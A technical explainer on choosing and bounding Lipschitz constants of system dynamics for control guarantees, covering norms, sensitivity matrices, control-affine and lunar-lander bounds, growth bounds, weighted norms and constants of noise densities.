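# Estimating Lipschitz constants of system dynamics from noise and input structure for robustness guarantees in control

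## Choosing the constant that a guarantee needs

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3 over some region, moving its input by one unit inside that region moves its output by at most three. Control engineers use the constant because they can test a machine, or a model of it, at only finitely many points, and a safety guarantee also has to cover the points in between. Methods that work from recorded data often assume the constant is known. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists it as a common requirement across several of the studies it covers. One system has many Lipschitz constants, and a proof that needs one of them can fail with another, so anyone using these methods has to determine which constant the proof needs before supplying its value.

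### A cart, a definition and a radius

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a cart on a straight track, these are its position in metres and its speed in metres per second. The control input is the quantity the controller chooses, here the acceleration from the motor. The transition map takes the current state and control input and returns either the rate of change of the state or the state one time step later. For the cart, the rate of change of position is the speed, and the rate of change of speed is the control input. A gust of wind adds process noise because it changes the cart's actual speed. A speedometer that reads 10.1 when the cart moves at 10 adds measurement noise, which affects the recorded speed but not the cart's motion.

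A function f has Lipschitz constant L over a region if, for every pair of points x and x′ in it,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the length of a vector. If L satisfies the inequality, so does any larger number, and the smallest number that satisfies it is the best constant. For a differentiable function of one variable on an interval, the best constant is the largest absolute slope, because the average slope between two points equals the slope somewhere between them. The best constant is 1 for the sine function and 10 for x² when x is between 0 and 5. Over the whole line, x² has no constant.

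Let m(x) be the clearance, in metres, between the cart and an obstacle after a manoeuvre that starts from state x, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of m. If the clearance measured in a test from x₀ is 0.6, then m(x) ≥ 0.6 − L‖x − x₀‖ for any other start x, so the clearance stays positive as long as ‖x − x₀‖ < 0.6/L. The radius of the region that one test covers is therefore the measured clearance divided by L, which is 0.2 for L = 3 and 0.1 for L = 6. In a system with six state coordinates, halving the radius multiplies the number of tests needed to cover a given region by roughly 2⁶, or 64, so engineers work hard to avoid a needlessly large constant.

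The margin is usually a function of the next state, so its Lipschitz constant and that of the transition map multiply. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) use a barrier function, a function of the state whose sign marks the safe set. They divide the state space into cells with recorded states at the corners and require the barrier condition to hold at every corner with an extra margin of b·L·c, where b bounds the steepness of the barrier function, L is the Lipschitz constant of the transition map, and c is the diameter of the cell. If the stricter condition holds at the corners, the ordinary one holds throughout the cell.

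The same reasoning applies to checking a model against recorded behaviour. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) considers a true map and a model that both have Lipschitz constant L and agree to within ε at every visited point. If every point in the region lies within ρ of a visited point, each function changes by at most Lρ between the two, so the map and the model differ by at most ε + 2Lρ anywhere in the region.

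### Which function, over which region

With separate Lipschitz constants Lˣ for the state and Lᵘ for the control input, the output changes by at most Lˣ times the state displacement plus Lᵘ times the input displacement. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues instead assume one constant for the state and input joined into a single vector. In the Euclidean norm, √((Lˣ)² + (Lᵘ)²) is always a valid joint constant. Conversely, a joint constant is valid for the state and the input separately, though it is often larger than necessary. Separate constants are worth estimating when a controller considers inputs that are absent from the data near the current state.

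A constant can also be global or local. With air drag, for example, the cart's speed could change at the rate u − 0.01·v·|v|. The slope of the drag term is 0.02·|v|, which is at most 0.4 for speeds up to 20 metres per second, at most 1 for speeds up to 50, and unbounded over all speeds. A local constant is smaller and sometimes the only one that exists, but the guarantee then requires a proof that the cart stays in the region where the constant holds. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a safety filter that recomputes its state constants at every step for this reason. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025), which computes sets of states that a system might reach, notes that each step can use a constant that holds only over the current set.

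A rate of change and a one-step map are easy to confuse because both are called "dynamics". Without drag, the cart's rate of change has state constant 1 in the Euclidean norm, and its one-step map with a 0.1-second step has state constant 1.051. This small difference matters because a one-step constant compounds. Over fifty steps, 1.051 grows to about 12, while 1 stays at 1. A direct calculation over the same five seconds gives a true constant of 5.2. Using the rate constant in place of the one-step constant therefore greatly underestimates the spread, while compounding the correct one-step constant overestimates it by more than a factor of two. For the control input, the constants are 1 for the rate and 0.1 for the step, so swapping them can cause a tenfold error.

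When process noise acts on the system, the next state is random, and a transition density describes how probable each next state is given the current state and input. The density's Lipschitz constant limits how much the density at a fixed next state changes when the current state moves. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) obtains such constants by taking partial derivatives of the density and maximising their norm. These constants behave very differently from those of the transition map. If the gusts on the cart are faint, the density of its next speed is a tall, narrow peak, and a small shift in the current speed can take the density at one particular value from the top of the peak almost to zero, while the output of the transition map hardly changes. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) notes that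 an error bound based on the density constant therefore grows to infinity as the standard deviation of the noise goes to zero.

Which Lipschitz constant is needed depends on the kind of guarantee. A worst-case guarantee concerns individual trajectories, so it needs the constant of the transition map. A guarantee about probabilities, computed on a finite abstraction (a model with finitely many states, each representing a cell of the real state space), needs the constant of the density or one for a distance between whole distributions, such as total variation.

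### Four forms of the constant

A single Lipschitz constant treats all directions alike, but few machines are equally sensitive in every direction. In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control*, Strong, Surya and colleagues (2026) give four ways to state the sensitivity of a transition map. They want to determine which state velocities are possible at a state x when the data contain an exact velocity only at another state x′, under the same control input. Their worst-case control method, the Data-Driven Hamiltonian, then plans against the least favourable of these velocities. In the table, dⱼ is the absolute displacement in state coordinate j, eᵢ is the absolute change in velocity component i, and ‖d‖ and ‖e‖ are the Euclidean lengths of the two vectors. The last column applies each form to the cart without drag, at a state that differs from a recorded one by 1.2 metres in position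 and 0.5 metres per second in velocity.

| Form | Inequality | Set around the recorded velocity | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scalar L | ‖e‖ ≤ L‖d‖ | Ball of radius L‖d‖ | Radius 1.3 |
| One number Lⱼ per state coordinate | ‖e‖ ≤ Σⱼ Lⱼdⱼ | Ball of radius Σⱼ Lⱼdⱼ | Radius 0.5 |
| One number Lᵢ per output component | eᵢ ≤ Lᵢ‖d‖ for each i | Box with half-widths Lᵢ‖d‖ | Half-widths 1.3 and 0 |
| Sensitivity matrix Lᵢⱼ | eᵢ ≤ Σⱼ Lᵢⱼdⱼ for each i | Box with half-widths Σⱼ Lᵢⱼdⱼ | Half-widths 0.5 and 0 |

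The cart's matrix has a single nonzero entry, a 1 that links speed to the rate of change of position. The scalar form does not use this structure, so a displacement in position, which has no effect on the cart's motion, widens the uncertainty in both components. Each form has a counterpart for the control input, which adds a term to the radius or the half-width.

Strong, Surya and colleagues compared the scalar constants with the matrices on the cart's equations, with a second control input added. With 500 samples drawn uniformly at random, the resulting controller's average cost was 3.22 with the scalar constants and 2.97 with the matrices, while the optimum was 2.96. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* also reports that using a separate constant for each dimension makes its bounds less conservative, especially when the dimensions have different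 scales.

The matrix, which they describe as the tightest of the four, is the tightest for the cart but not for every system. For example, a map that rotates the plane by 45 degrees has a scalar constant of 1 and a sensitivity matrix whose entries are all about 0.71. For a displacement of one unit in each coordinate, the scalar gives a ball of radius 1.41, and the matrix gives a box with half-widths of 1.41. The box contains the whole ball, so the matrix gives the looser bound here. The matrix helps when many of its entries are zero or small. When both forms are available, a guarantee can use the overlap of the ball and the box, since the true velocity lies in both.

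We can compute the coarser constants directly from the matrix. The Euclidean length of column j is a valid constant for state coordinate j, and the length of row i is a valid constant for output component i. The largest singular value (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector) is a valid scalar constant, and Strong, Surya and colleagues obtain one this way for a simulated lunar lander. The reverse conversion recovers very little, because if we know only a scalar L, the best we can do is set every entry to L.

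### Matching the norms

A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure displacement. Among the common choices, the 1-norm adds the absolute values of the coordinates, the maximum norm takes the largest of them, and the Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, state that the smallest Lipschitz constant of a differentiable, single-output Lipschitz function on an open convex region is the largest value of the *dual* norm of its gradient, the vector of partial derivatives. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) defines the dual norm of a vector θ as the largest inner product of θ with any vector of norm at most one. The 1-norm and the maximum norm are duals of each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

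The right constant is the largest partial derivative when the displacement is measured in the 1-norm, and it comes from the sum of the absolute partial derivatives when the displacement is measured in the maximum norm.

Suppose a function has partial derivatives 3 and 4 everywhere, and both coordinates increase by 0.1. The output changes by 0.7. Multiplying the largest partial derivative by the maximum-norm displacement gives 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than the actual change. Multiplying the sum of the derivatives by the same displacement gives 7 × 0.1 = 0.7, which is exact. Multiplying the largest derivative by the 1-norm displacement gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is a safe bound. With d coordinates, the product of the largest derivative and the maximum-norm displacement can be too small by a factor of d.

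This error is easy to make because the "infinity norm", another name for the maximum norm, can be applied to the gradient or to the displacement. Zhang and Soudjani (2026), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, apply it to the gradient, estimating the constant of a transition density as its largest partial derivative over all state coordinates. Latorre and colleagues apply it to the displacement when they compute an infinity-norm constant for a neural network, so they bound the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. Zhang and Soudjani multiply their constant by the diameter of a cell without specifying the norm for that diameter. A square cell with sides of 0.1 has diameter 0.1 in the maximum norm, 0.14 in the Euclidean norm and 0.2 in the 1-norm. In general, only the 1-norm diameter is safe to use with the largest partial derivative.

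For a map with several outputs, the choice of output norm also matters. Given a sensitivity matrix, the largest row sum is a valid constant when the maximum norm measures both displacement and output, and the largest column sum is valid when the 1-norm measures both. Units matter too, because a norm that adds metres to metres per second changes if metres are replaced by kilometres. The safety filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* divides each output component by its own scale before taking the norm.

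### Systems with no finite constant

A cart moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second covers one metre in a step of 0.1 seconds. If it starts 1.001 metres from the wall, it ends the step still moving at 10 metres per second. If it starts 0.999 metres away, it hits the wall and rebounds at, say, 8 metres per second. The two starts are 2 millimetres apart and the final velocities differ by 18 metres per second, a ratio of 9,000 per second. This ratio grows without limit as the starts get closer together on either side of one metre, so no Lipschitz constant exists for a region that contains such starts. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* excludes walls from its coverage result for this reason.

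Switching has the same effect. A controller that applies full thrust on one side of a threshold and full braking on the other makes the combined system jump there, even if the vehicle's own transition map is smooth. A continuous function can also lack a Lipschitz constant. For example, the outflow of a draining tank varies with the square root of the depth, whose slope grows without bound as the tank empties. For impacts and switches, the usual remedy is to use a separate constant for each mode, but a check at one point then extends only to the boundary of its mode. The data may not show that a constant is missing, because the largest slope in a finite record is always finite.

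### An upper bound or an estimate

The radius calculation is valid if and only if it uses a number at or above the true Lipschitz constant, the smallest one that holds for the system. Suppose the steepest slope between recorded points is 2.9. This shows that the true constant is at least 2.9 but gives no upper bound. With a margin of 0.6, an engineer who uses 2.9 will declare a radius of 0.6/2.9 ≈ 0.207 safe. If the true constant is 4, the guarantee holds only up to a radius of 0.6/4 = 0.15.

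Latorre and colleagues argue that, for neural networks, lower bounds and heuristic estimates give a general sense of robustness, but a certificate requires a true upper bound. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) also treats slopes computed from data as underestimates, and it rejects a common correction that inflates them because that correction is provably unreliable even for functions with a global Lipschitz constant. A point estimate, such as the average over repeated runs that Zhang and Soudjani compute, may be above or below the true constant. It can support a guarantee only together with a bound on its error, and the guarantee then holds with the same probability as that bound.

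Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues assume a known constant that need not be tight, and justify this by pointing to the many published estimation methods. Those methods only partly support the assumption, because their estimates are not automatically upper bounds. Overestimating the constant worsens performance. When Strong, Surya and colleagues doubled the true sensitivity matrices in their cart-like problem, the average control cost rose by 4 to 34 per cent, depending on the dataset, and quadrupling them raised it by 10 to 61 per cent. They did not test constants that were too small, because those void the guarantee.

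## Bounds from known equations and the way inputs enter

An engineer who has the equations of motion can compute a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the transition map. Its entry (i, j) is the rate at which output component i changes with coordinate j when everything else is fixed. Suppose the absolute value of that entry never exceeds Lᵢⱼ over the allowed states and inputs. Then moving in a straight line from state x to state x′ changes component i by at most Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ|xⱼ − x′ⱼ|, so the numbers Lᵢⱼ form a sensitivity matrix.

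The engineer writes out the Jacobian, finds the largest absolute value of each entry over the allowed states and inputs, and keeps every zero entry as zero. The argument uses the straight line between two states, so the bounds must hold along the whole line. If the allowed states surround an obstacle, that line can pass through the obstacle, and the engineer has to bound the derivatives there too.

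Many zeros in the Jacobian follow from a machine's structure, even when its full equations are unknown. Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues (2020), in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems*, consider a vehicle whose dynamics have suddenly changed, so the old model no longer applies. One of their examples is a unicycle robot, whose state is its position in the plane and its heading, and whose inputs are its speed and turning rate. Its motion depends on its heading but not its position, so six of the nine entries in its state Jacobian are zero. Without this knowledge, their method must assume that each component of the dynamics could be equally sensitive to all three coordinates. If a component is known only to never decrease as some coordinate grows, the method can discard the negative half of the range for the corresponding entry.

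Another way to use structure is to isolate the part of the dynamics that needs a Lipschitz constant. Chang, Shakeri and Mesbahi (2026), in *Joint Observer-Based Output-Feedback Robust Guidance and Control Funnel Synthesis*, write the dynamics as a known linear system plus a nonlinear function of only some combinations of the states and inputs. Only the nonlinear function then needs a constant, but they estimate it from samples, so it is not a proven bound.

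### Control-affine systems

In a control-affine system, the rate of change of the state is f(x) + G(x)u. The drift f describes the motion with the inputs at zero, and the input matrix G describes how strongly each input acts at each state. For two states x and x′ under the same input, component i of the rate differs by

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)] + Σₗ [Gᵢₗ(x) − Gᵢₗ(x′)]uₗ.

Bounding each bracket separately gives the entry

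Lᵢⱼ = max|∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ| + Σₗ max|∂Gᵢₗ/∂xⱼ| · max|uₗ|,

which is the drift's sensitivity plus the input matrix's sensitivity times the largest allowed input. If the input matrix is the same at every state, as it is for a cart whose motor pushes equally hard everywhere, the second term vanishes. Otherwise a stronger motor makes the system more sensitive to its state. The sensitivity to the input itself is simpler, because changing uₗ by one unit changes component i by Gᵢₗ(x), so the bound is the largest |Gᵢₗ| over the allowed states.

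Djeumou and colleagues apply this formula with one constant per component of f and G. For the unicycle, with speeds up to 3, they use deliberately loose constants of 0.01 for the drift and 1.1 for the entries that convert speed into motion. The resulting constants are 0.01 + 1.1 × 3 = 3.31 for each position component and 0.32 for the heading. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a scalar constant of about 4.7. In the true equations, the derivatives with respect to heading are the speed times a sine and the speed times a cosine, so the exact Euclidean constant is 3.

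Some systems can be checked without a Lipschitz constant for the input. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, the training method verifies the trajectories under the smallest and largest allowed inputs. If every state component responds monotonically to the input, and the order of the responses persists over the two steps considered, any intermediate input gives a state between the two verified ones. This argument can fail when several inputs interact or when an input's effect reverses direction.

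### The lunar lander

Strong, Surya and colleagues derive both kinds of bound for a simulated lunar lander. Its six states are horizontal position and speed, vertical position and speed, tilt angle θ and angular velocity. Its main thruster has strength 9 and its two side thrusters have strength 3 each, with settings u₁, u₂ and u₃ between 0 and 1. The mass and the moment of inertia are both 1. With the side thrusters at angle 0, so that they push at right angles to the main one, the equations for the accelerations are

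horizontal: −9u₁ sin θ − 3(u₂ − u₃) cos θ

vertical: 9u₁ cos θ − 3(u₂ − u₃) sin θ − 1.62

angular: −3(u₂ − u₃).

The other three equations say only that position changes at the rate of speed and angle at the rate of angular velocity. Of the 36 entries in the state Jacobian, 31 are zero and three are exactly 1. The remaining two are the effects of the angle on the horizontal and vertical accelerations. For the horizontal one, differentiating gives

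−9u₁ cos θ + 3(u₂ − u₃) sin θ.

The control-affine formula treats the three thrusters separately and takes the worst case for each, which gives the paper's simple bound of 9 + 3 + 3 = 15. But the side thrusters push in opposite directions, so only the difference u₂ − u₃ matters, and its magnitude is at most 1. This gives the paper's refined bound of 9 + 3 = 12.

The exact maximum is lower still, because the sine and cosine of one angle cannot both equal 1. The largest value of a cos θ + b sin θ is √(a² + b²). At any fixed angle the entry is linear in the thruster settings, so its absolute value is largest when each thruster is either off or fully on. The worst combination is full main thrust with one side thruster, which gives √(81 + 9) = √90, or about 9.49. With only u₁ and u₃ on, the entry reaches this size at a tilt of 18.4 degrees. The vertical entry has the same maximum at a different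 tilt. The refined bound of 12 is therefore valid but 26 per cent too large.

Tilting the lander rotates the force from its engines, and a rotating force vector changes at a rate per radian equal to its magnitude, so the sensitivity to the angle cannot exceed the total thrust. When both states receive the same known input, we can use the thrust at that input instead of the largest thrust available. At hover, where the main engine just balances gravity, the thrust and therefore the bound are 1.62, less than a seventh of the 12 given by the largest thrust.

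The columns of the refined matrix are orthogonal, so its singular values are the columns' lengths. The angle column contains 12 twice and has length 12√2, or about 17. The other nonzero columns have length 1, so the scalar constant from this matrix is 12√2. The exact scalar constant is again √90, because the two angle entries are the horizontal and vertical components of one rotated force and cannot both be at their maximum. A matrix of separate maxima omits this constraint, which also raises the constant for the control input from its exact value of 9 to 14.2.

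As with the cart, the scalar bound also grows with a shift in position, even though the shift has no effect on the rates of change. For two states that differ only by 10 metres in horizontal position, the matrix bounds the difference in their rates of change by zero. The scalar bound allows a difference of 170, although the engines cannot produce an acceleration above 9.49. If the engineer knows that three of the equations only state that position and angle are integrals of other states, the uncertainty in those three components disappears for every displacement.

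### Entries that resist hand calculation

Interval arithmetic can bound a Jacobian entry when the algebra is too long to do by hand. It replaces each number with a range and each operation with a rule for ranges, so adding [1, 2] to [3, 5] gives [4, 7]. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) combines interval arithmetic with automatic differentiation, which turns the code for a function into code for its derivatives. Running the derivative code on ranges gives bounds on every Jacobian entry that hold over a whole box of states.

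The enclosure is often too wide, because the method treats each appearance of a variable as independent. The result therefore depends on how an expression is written. For the lander's horizontal entry, interval arithmetic over all angles gives 15 if the code contains 3u₂ sin θ − 3u₃ sin θ as two terms, but 12 if it contains 3(u₂ − u₃) sin θ. Dividing the range of angles into pieces and taking the largest result brings either version close to the exact value. With pieces one degree wide, the bound is below 9.54.

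Harapanahalli and colleagues also narrow the bounds by moving one coordinate at a time. While the first coordinate moves, the others stay at the centre of the box, so the first column of the Jacobian needs a bound only along that line. The second column needs a bound only where the first two coordinates vary, and so on. For the function (x₁ + x₂)² with both coordinates between −0.1 and 0.1, an ordinary Jacobian enclosure bounds the output by ±0.08, and the one-at-a-time version by ±0.06. Derivative bounds are not always the best way to bound an output. Interval arithmetic applied directly to this function gives the exact range, from 0 to 0.04, because its rule for squares excludes negative values. The 2024 version of their software does not bound floating-point rounding errors, so its results can be wrong in the last digits.

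### Errors over many steps

A controller that plans ahead needs to know how far two trajectories can separate over many steps. With a one-step state constant L and input constant Lᵘ, the bound in *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) is

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ Lᵗ‖x₀ − x′₀‖ + Lᵘ Σₗ Lᵗ⁻¹⁻ˡ‖uₗ − u′ₗ‖,

where the sum runs over the steps l from 0 to t − 1. An early difference in the input therefore counts for more than a late one.

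For the lander with a time step of 0.02 seconds, the one-step scalar constant is 1 + 0.02 × 17 = 1.34. After fifty steps, or one second, the factor is 1.34⁵⁰, about 2.3 million (2.2 million if 12√2 is not rounded to 17). Even the exact scalar, √90, gives a factor of 5,900.

The matrix calculation gives a very different answer. Let M be the refined sensitivity matrix and I the identity matrix, so that the one-step matrix is I + 0.02M. In its fiftieth power, the entry for the effect of angular velocity on horizontal position is 19,600 × 0.02³ × 12 = 1.88. An error in angular velocity takes three separate steps to reach position, because it must first change the angle, which then changes the speed, which then changes the position. There are 19,600 ways to choose these three steps out of fifty. Position does not feed back into angular velocity in the lander's equations, so the effect grows like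 the cube of time and not exponentially.

| Bound on the two angle entries | Scalar constant from the matrix | Scalar factor after one second | Metres of position error per radian per second, from the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21.2 | 48 million | 2.35 |
| 12 | 17.0 | 2.2 million | 1.88 |
| √90 | 13.4 | 145,000 | 1.49 |

Tightening the entries improves the scalar factor several hundredfold, but keeping the matrix improves it far more, because most of the loss comes from reducing the matrix to a scalar before multiplying. An engineer who needs a single number for the whole second can take the largest singular value of the fifty-step matrix, which is about 21 for the refined bound.

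Matrix bounds are not always tighter than scalar ones. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) proves that the product of the absolute one-step matrices is at least as large, entry by entry, as the absolute value of the true multi-step matrix, with equality when the one-step matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries. In other cases, the computed box can grow even though the true set does not, an error called the wrapping effect. For example, eight 45-degree rotations return every point to its start, but multiplying by the absolute matrices turns a box with half-widths of 1 into one with half-widths of 16. The scalar constant stays at 1.

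These calculations assume that both trajectories receive the same inputs. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) addresses the case of a feedback controller, which chooses its input from the actual state. If a reference trajectory receives the same input at each step, the input affects both trajectories equally, and the gap between them depends on the constant of the system without the controller. The same reasoning applies when a controller has only an estimate of the state. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026), the true state and its estimate evolve under one shared input, and the estimator adds its own correction.

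If each trajectory instead has its own feedback, the Jacobian has to include the derivative of the controller. For the system ẋ = x + u, the distance between two trajectories with the same input grows by a factor of e each second. If each uses the feedback u = −3x, the equation becomes ẋ = −2x and they approach each other. van Wijk and colleagues compute the sensitivity of a controlled system by integrating its Jacobian along a simulated trajectory. The result is exact for very small displacements from that trajectory, but a bound for a whole box requires bounding the Jacobian throughout the region that the trajectories cross.

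### Growth bounds and the sign of the diagonal

Symbolic control is the design of a controller on a finite abstraction. The designer has to know which cells the system can reach from a given cell. For this purpose, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, define a growth bound. It takes the half-widths r of a cell and an input u, and it returns half-widths for a box around the trajectory from the cell's centre. At the end of the sampling time τ, this box contains every trajectory that started in the cell. For a disturbance of size at most w in each component, their formula is

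β(r, u) = e^(L(u)τ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(L(u)s) w ds.

The entries of the matrix L(u) are upper bounds on the absolute values of the partial derivatives, except on the diagonal, where they are upper bounds on the signed derivatives. As the steps become infinitely short, the many-step power approaches the matrix exponential e^(Lτ). For the lander over one second, the exponential gives 12/6 = 2 for the effect of angular velocity on position, close to the 1.88 from fifty steps.

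The diagonal can keep its sign because, when coordinate i of one trajectory is about to leave the box, the gap in that coordinate is at its limit and its direction is known. If the diagonal derivative is negative, it pulls the coordinate back. The gaps in the other coordinates could have either sign, so the bound must use the worse sign for each.

Replacing a negative entry with its absolute value can make a valid bound useless. Suppose the system ẋ = −2x has an initial half-width of 1 and is subject to a disturbance of up to 0.1. With the signed entry −2, the initial uncertainty shrinks to 0.00005 after five seconds, and the disturbance contributes at most 0.05. With the absolute value 2, the bounds on these contributions are about 22,000 and 1,100. The sign also matters for one-step maps. With a step of 0.02 seconds, the derivative of the map is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, so 50 steps multiply the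 initial uncertainty by 0.13. Using the absolute value gives 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 instead, and the factor over 50 steps becomes 7.1.

The derivative bounds must hold over a convex region that contains the trajectories throughout the sampling step, but finding that region seems to require already knowing how far the trajectories can go. Djeumou and colleagues address this by looking for a box that contains the starting set together with every change that the rates inside the box could cause during the step. They prove that such a box exists if √n·β·Δt is below 1, where n is the number of states, β is here the scalar constant from their control-affine formula, and Δt is the length of the step. For the unicycle with the loose constants, this allows steps of up to 0.12 seconds.

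Reissig and colleagues also let the matrix depend on the input, and in one of their examples this determines whether a controller exists. A car has to patrol between two areas of a maze. The matrix entry for the effect of heading on position is |u₁|√(1 + tan²(u₂)/4), where u₁ is the speed and u₂ the steering angle, and all other entries are zero. This entry is 0.3 at a speed of 0.3 with straight wheels, while its largest value over all inputs used is about 1.06. With a separate matrix for each input, they computed an abstraction with 37 million transitions in 2.25 seconds and found a controller in another 0.54 seconds. When they used the largest value for every input, the abstraction had 43 million transitions and the control problem had no solution.

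Uncertainty in the input enters through w. In a second example, an aircraft lands with errors of up to 5,000 newtons in thrust and 0.25 degrees in angle of attack. Multiplying these errors by bounds on the input sensitivities gives disturbances of at most 0.108 in the rate of change of speed and 0.002 in the rate of change of the flight-path angle. The altitude equation contains neither input, so its disturbance is zero.

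A growth bound can still miss stability that comes from rotation. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, give a linear system whose matrix has rows (−1, −1) and (2, −1). Any two trajectories approach each other in Euclidean distance at a rate of at least 0.5. A growth bound replaces the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values. The resulting matrix has the eigenvalue √2 − 1, about 0.41, so the bounding box grows exponentially.

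### Units and weighted norms

If we measure the lander's angle and angular velocity in degrees instead of radians, its scalar constant falls from 17 to 1, although the lander itself has not changed. The two entries of 12 become 0.21 because one degree is a much smaller rotation than one radian, and the columns of length 1 are now the longest. An initial error of one radian per second now has length 57, so the bound accounts for this larger scale once at the start instead of at every step. Over fifty steps, the error bound grows by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰ = 2.69, which limits the resulting position error to 57 × 2.69, or about 154 metres. In radians, the limit was 2.2 million metres.

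Degrees are an arbitrary unit, and a weighted norm can replace them with a better one. It multiplies each coordinate by a positive weight before measuring length, which multiplies entry (i, j) of the Jacobian by the weight of i divided by the weight of j. Weighting the lander's angle and angular velocity by 17 also gives a scalar constant of 1, and the bound on the position error falls to 46 metres. Choosing the weights specifically for this bound lowers it to 11.5 metres. The sensitivity matrix gives 1.88 metres regardless of the units used in the calculation, because the conversion factors in its entries and in the displacements cancel. A scalar in well-chosen units is most useful when the later proof accepts only a single number.

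Davydov and colleagues show how to choose weights systematically. They use the logarithmic norm of a matrix A, defined as the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero. It acts as a Lipschitz constant for a rate of change but can be negative, in which case trajectories approach each other. In the maximum norm, it is the largest row sum, counting the diagonal entry with its sign and the others by absolute value. For the 1-norm and the maximum norm, solving a linear program for each of a series of candidate growth rates gives the best weights.

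For a matrix with no negative entries off the diagonal, suitable weights bring the logarithmic norm as close as desired to the largest real part of any eigenvalue. All the eigenvalues of the lander's matrix are zero, so we can make its rate of growth as small as we like by choosing a suitable norm. But the weights become more unequal as the rate falls, and a bound in such a norm becomes loose when we convert it back into metres.

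When the Jacobian varies over a region, one set of weights has to work for all its values. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) replaces the matrix of intervals with the finite set of its corners, the matrices in which every uncertain entry is at one end of its range. The logarithmic norm is convex, so its largest value occurs at a corner. The lander has two uncertain entries and needs four evaluations, but each further uncertain entry doubles the number, so a system with twenty would need about a million.

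## Bounds from the noise distribution

Bounds on individual trajectories grow at every step when a system is unstable. Random noise can improve guarantees about probabilities, because it makes the distribution of the next state less sensitive to the starting state.

Suppose that in still air the cart would reach a speed of 10.00 metres per second from one start and 10.01 from another, and that the speed limit is 10.005. The probability of exceeding the limit is 0 from the first start and 1 from the second. If gusts add a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the speed, these probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54. The gusts spread each outcome over a range much wider than the gap between the two, so the distributions overlap almost completely.

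The simplest case is additive noise, where the next state is m(x, u) + w. Here m is the transition map without noise, and w is a random vector whose distribution does not depend on the state or the input.

### The density constant

If w has density p, the transition density at a next state y is p(y − m(x, u)). Changing the current state slides the noise density along without altering its shape, so the chain rule gives

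∂/∂xⱼ p(y − m(x, u)) = −∇p(y − m(x, u)) · ∂m/∂xⱼ.

The density's Lipschitz constant with respect to the current state is therefore at most the steepest slope of the noise density times the Lipschitz constant of m. For a scalar system with m = ax, it equals this product.

A Gaussian density with standard deviation σ is steepest one standard deviation from its centre, where the slope is 1/(σ²√(2πe)), or about 0.242/σ². The Lipschitz constant is therefore |a|/(σ²√(2πe)). A Cauchy density with scale γ, γ/(π(z² + γ²)), is steepest at z = ±γ/√3, which gives a constant of |a|·3√3/(8πγ²), or about 0.207|a|/γ². Cauchy noise has infinite variance, but the constant is still finite because it depends on the noise only through the density's maximum slope.

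Zhang and Soudjani give the true constants of several systems to test a method that estimates them from samples. For Cauchy noise with a = 2 and γ = 1, they report 0.4135, which matches the formula. Another system has a = 0.5 and noise drawn from a unit Gaussian centred at 3 with probability 0.8 and from one centred at −3 otherwise. The two peaks are too far apart to affect each other's slopes, so the steepest slope is 0.8 × 0.242, and multiplying it by a gives their value of 0.0968.

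In several dimensions the noise has a covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying a vector by Σ^(-1/2) rescales and rotates it so that its length counts standard deviations of the noise. For Gaussian noise in d dimensions, the constant for state coordinate j is

Lⱼ = max ‖Σ^(-1/2) ∂m/∂xⱼ‖ / (√e · (2π)^(d/2) · √det Σ),

where the maximum runs over the allowed states and inputs. In the two-dimensional example of Zhang and Soudjani, m(x) = Ax with A = diag(2, 1), and the noise has unit variance in each coordinate. The formula gives 2/(2π√e) = 0.193 for the first coordinate and 0.097 for the second. They report the larger one, 0.1931, which suits displacements in the 1-norm. For the maximum norm the constant is 0.216, which is less than the sum of the two because the two slopes peak at different next states.

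### Current state and next state

A transition density has one Lipschitz constant in the current state and another in the next state. The next-state constant bounds how fast the density changes with the next state when the current state is fixed. It equals the steepest slope of the noise density, and the current-state constant is that slope times |a|. Soudjani and Abate use both constants in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*. With σ = 0.1, the next-state constant is 24.2 for any a, while the current-state constant is 29.0 for a = 1.2 and 19.4 for a = 0.8.

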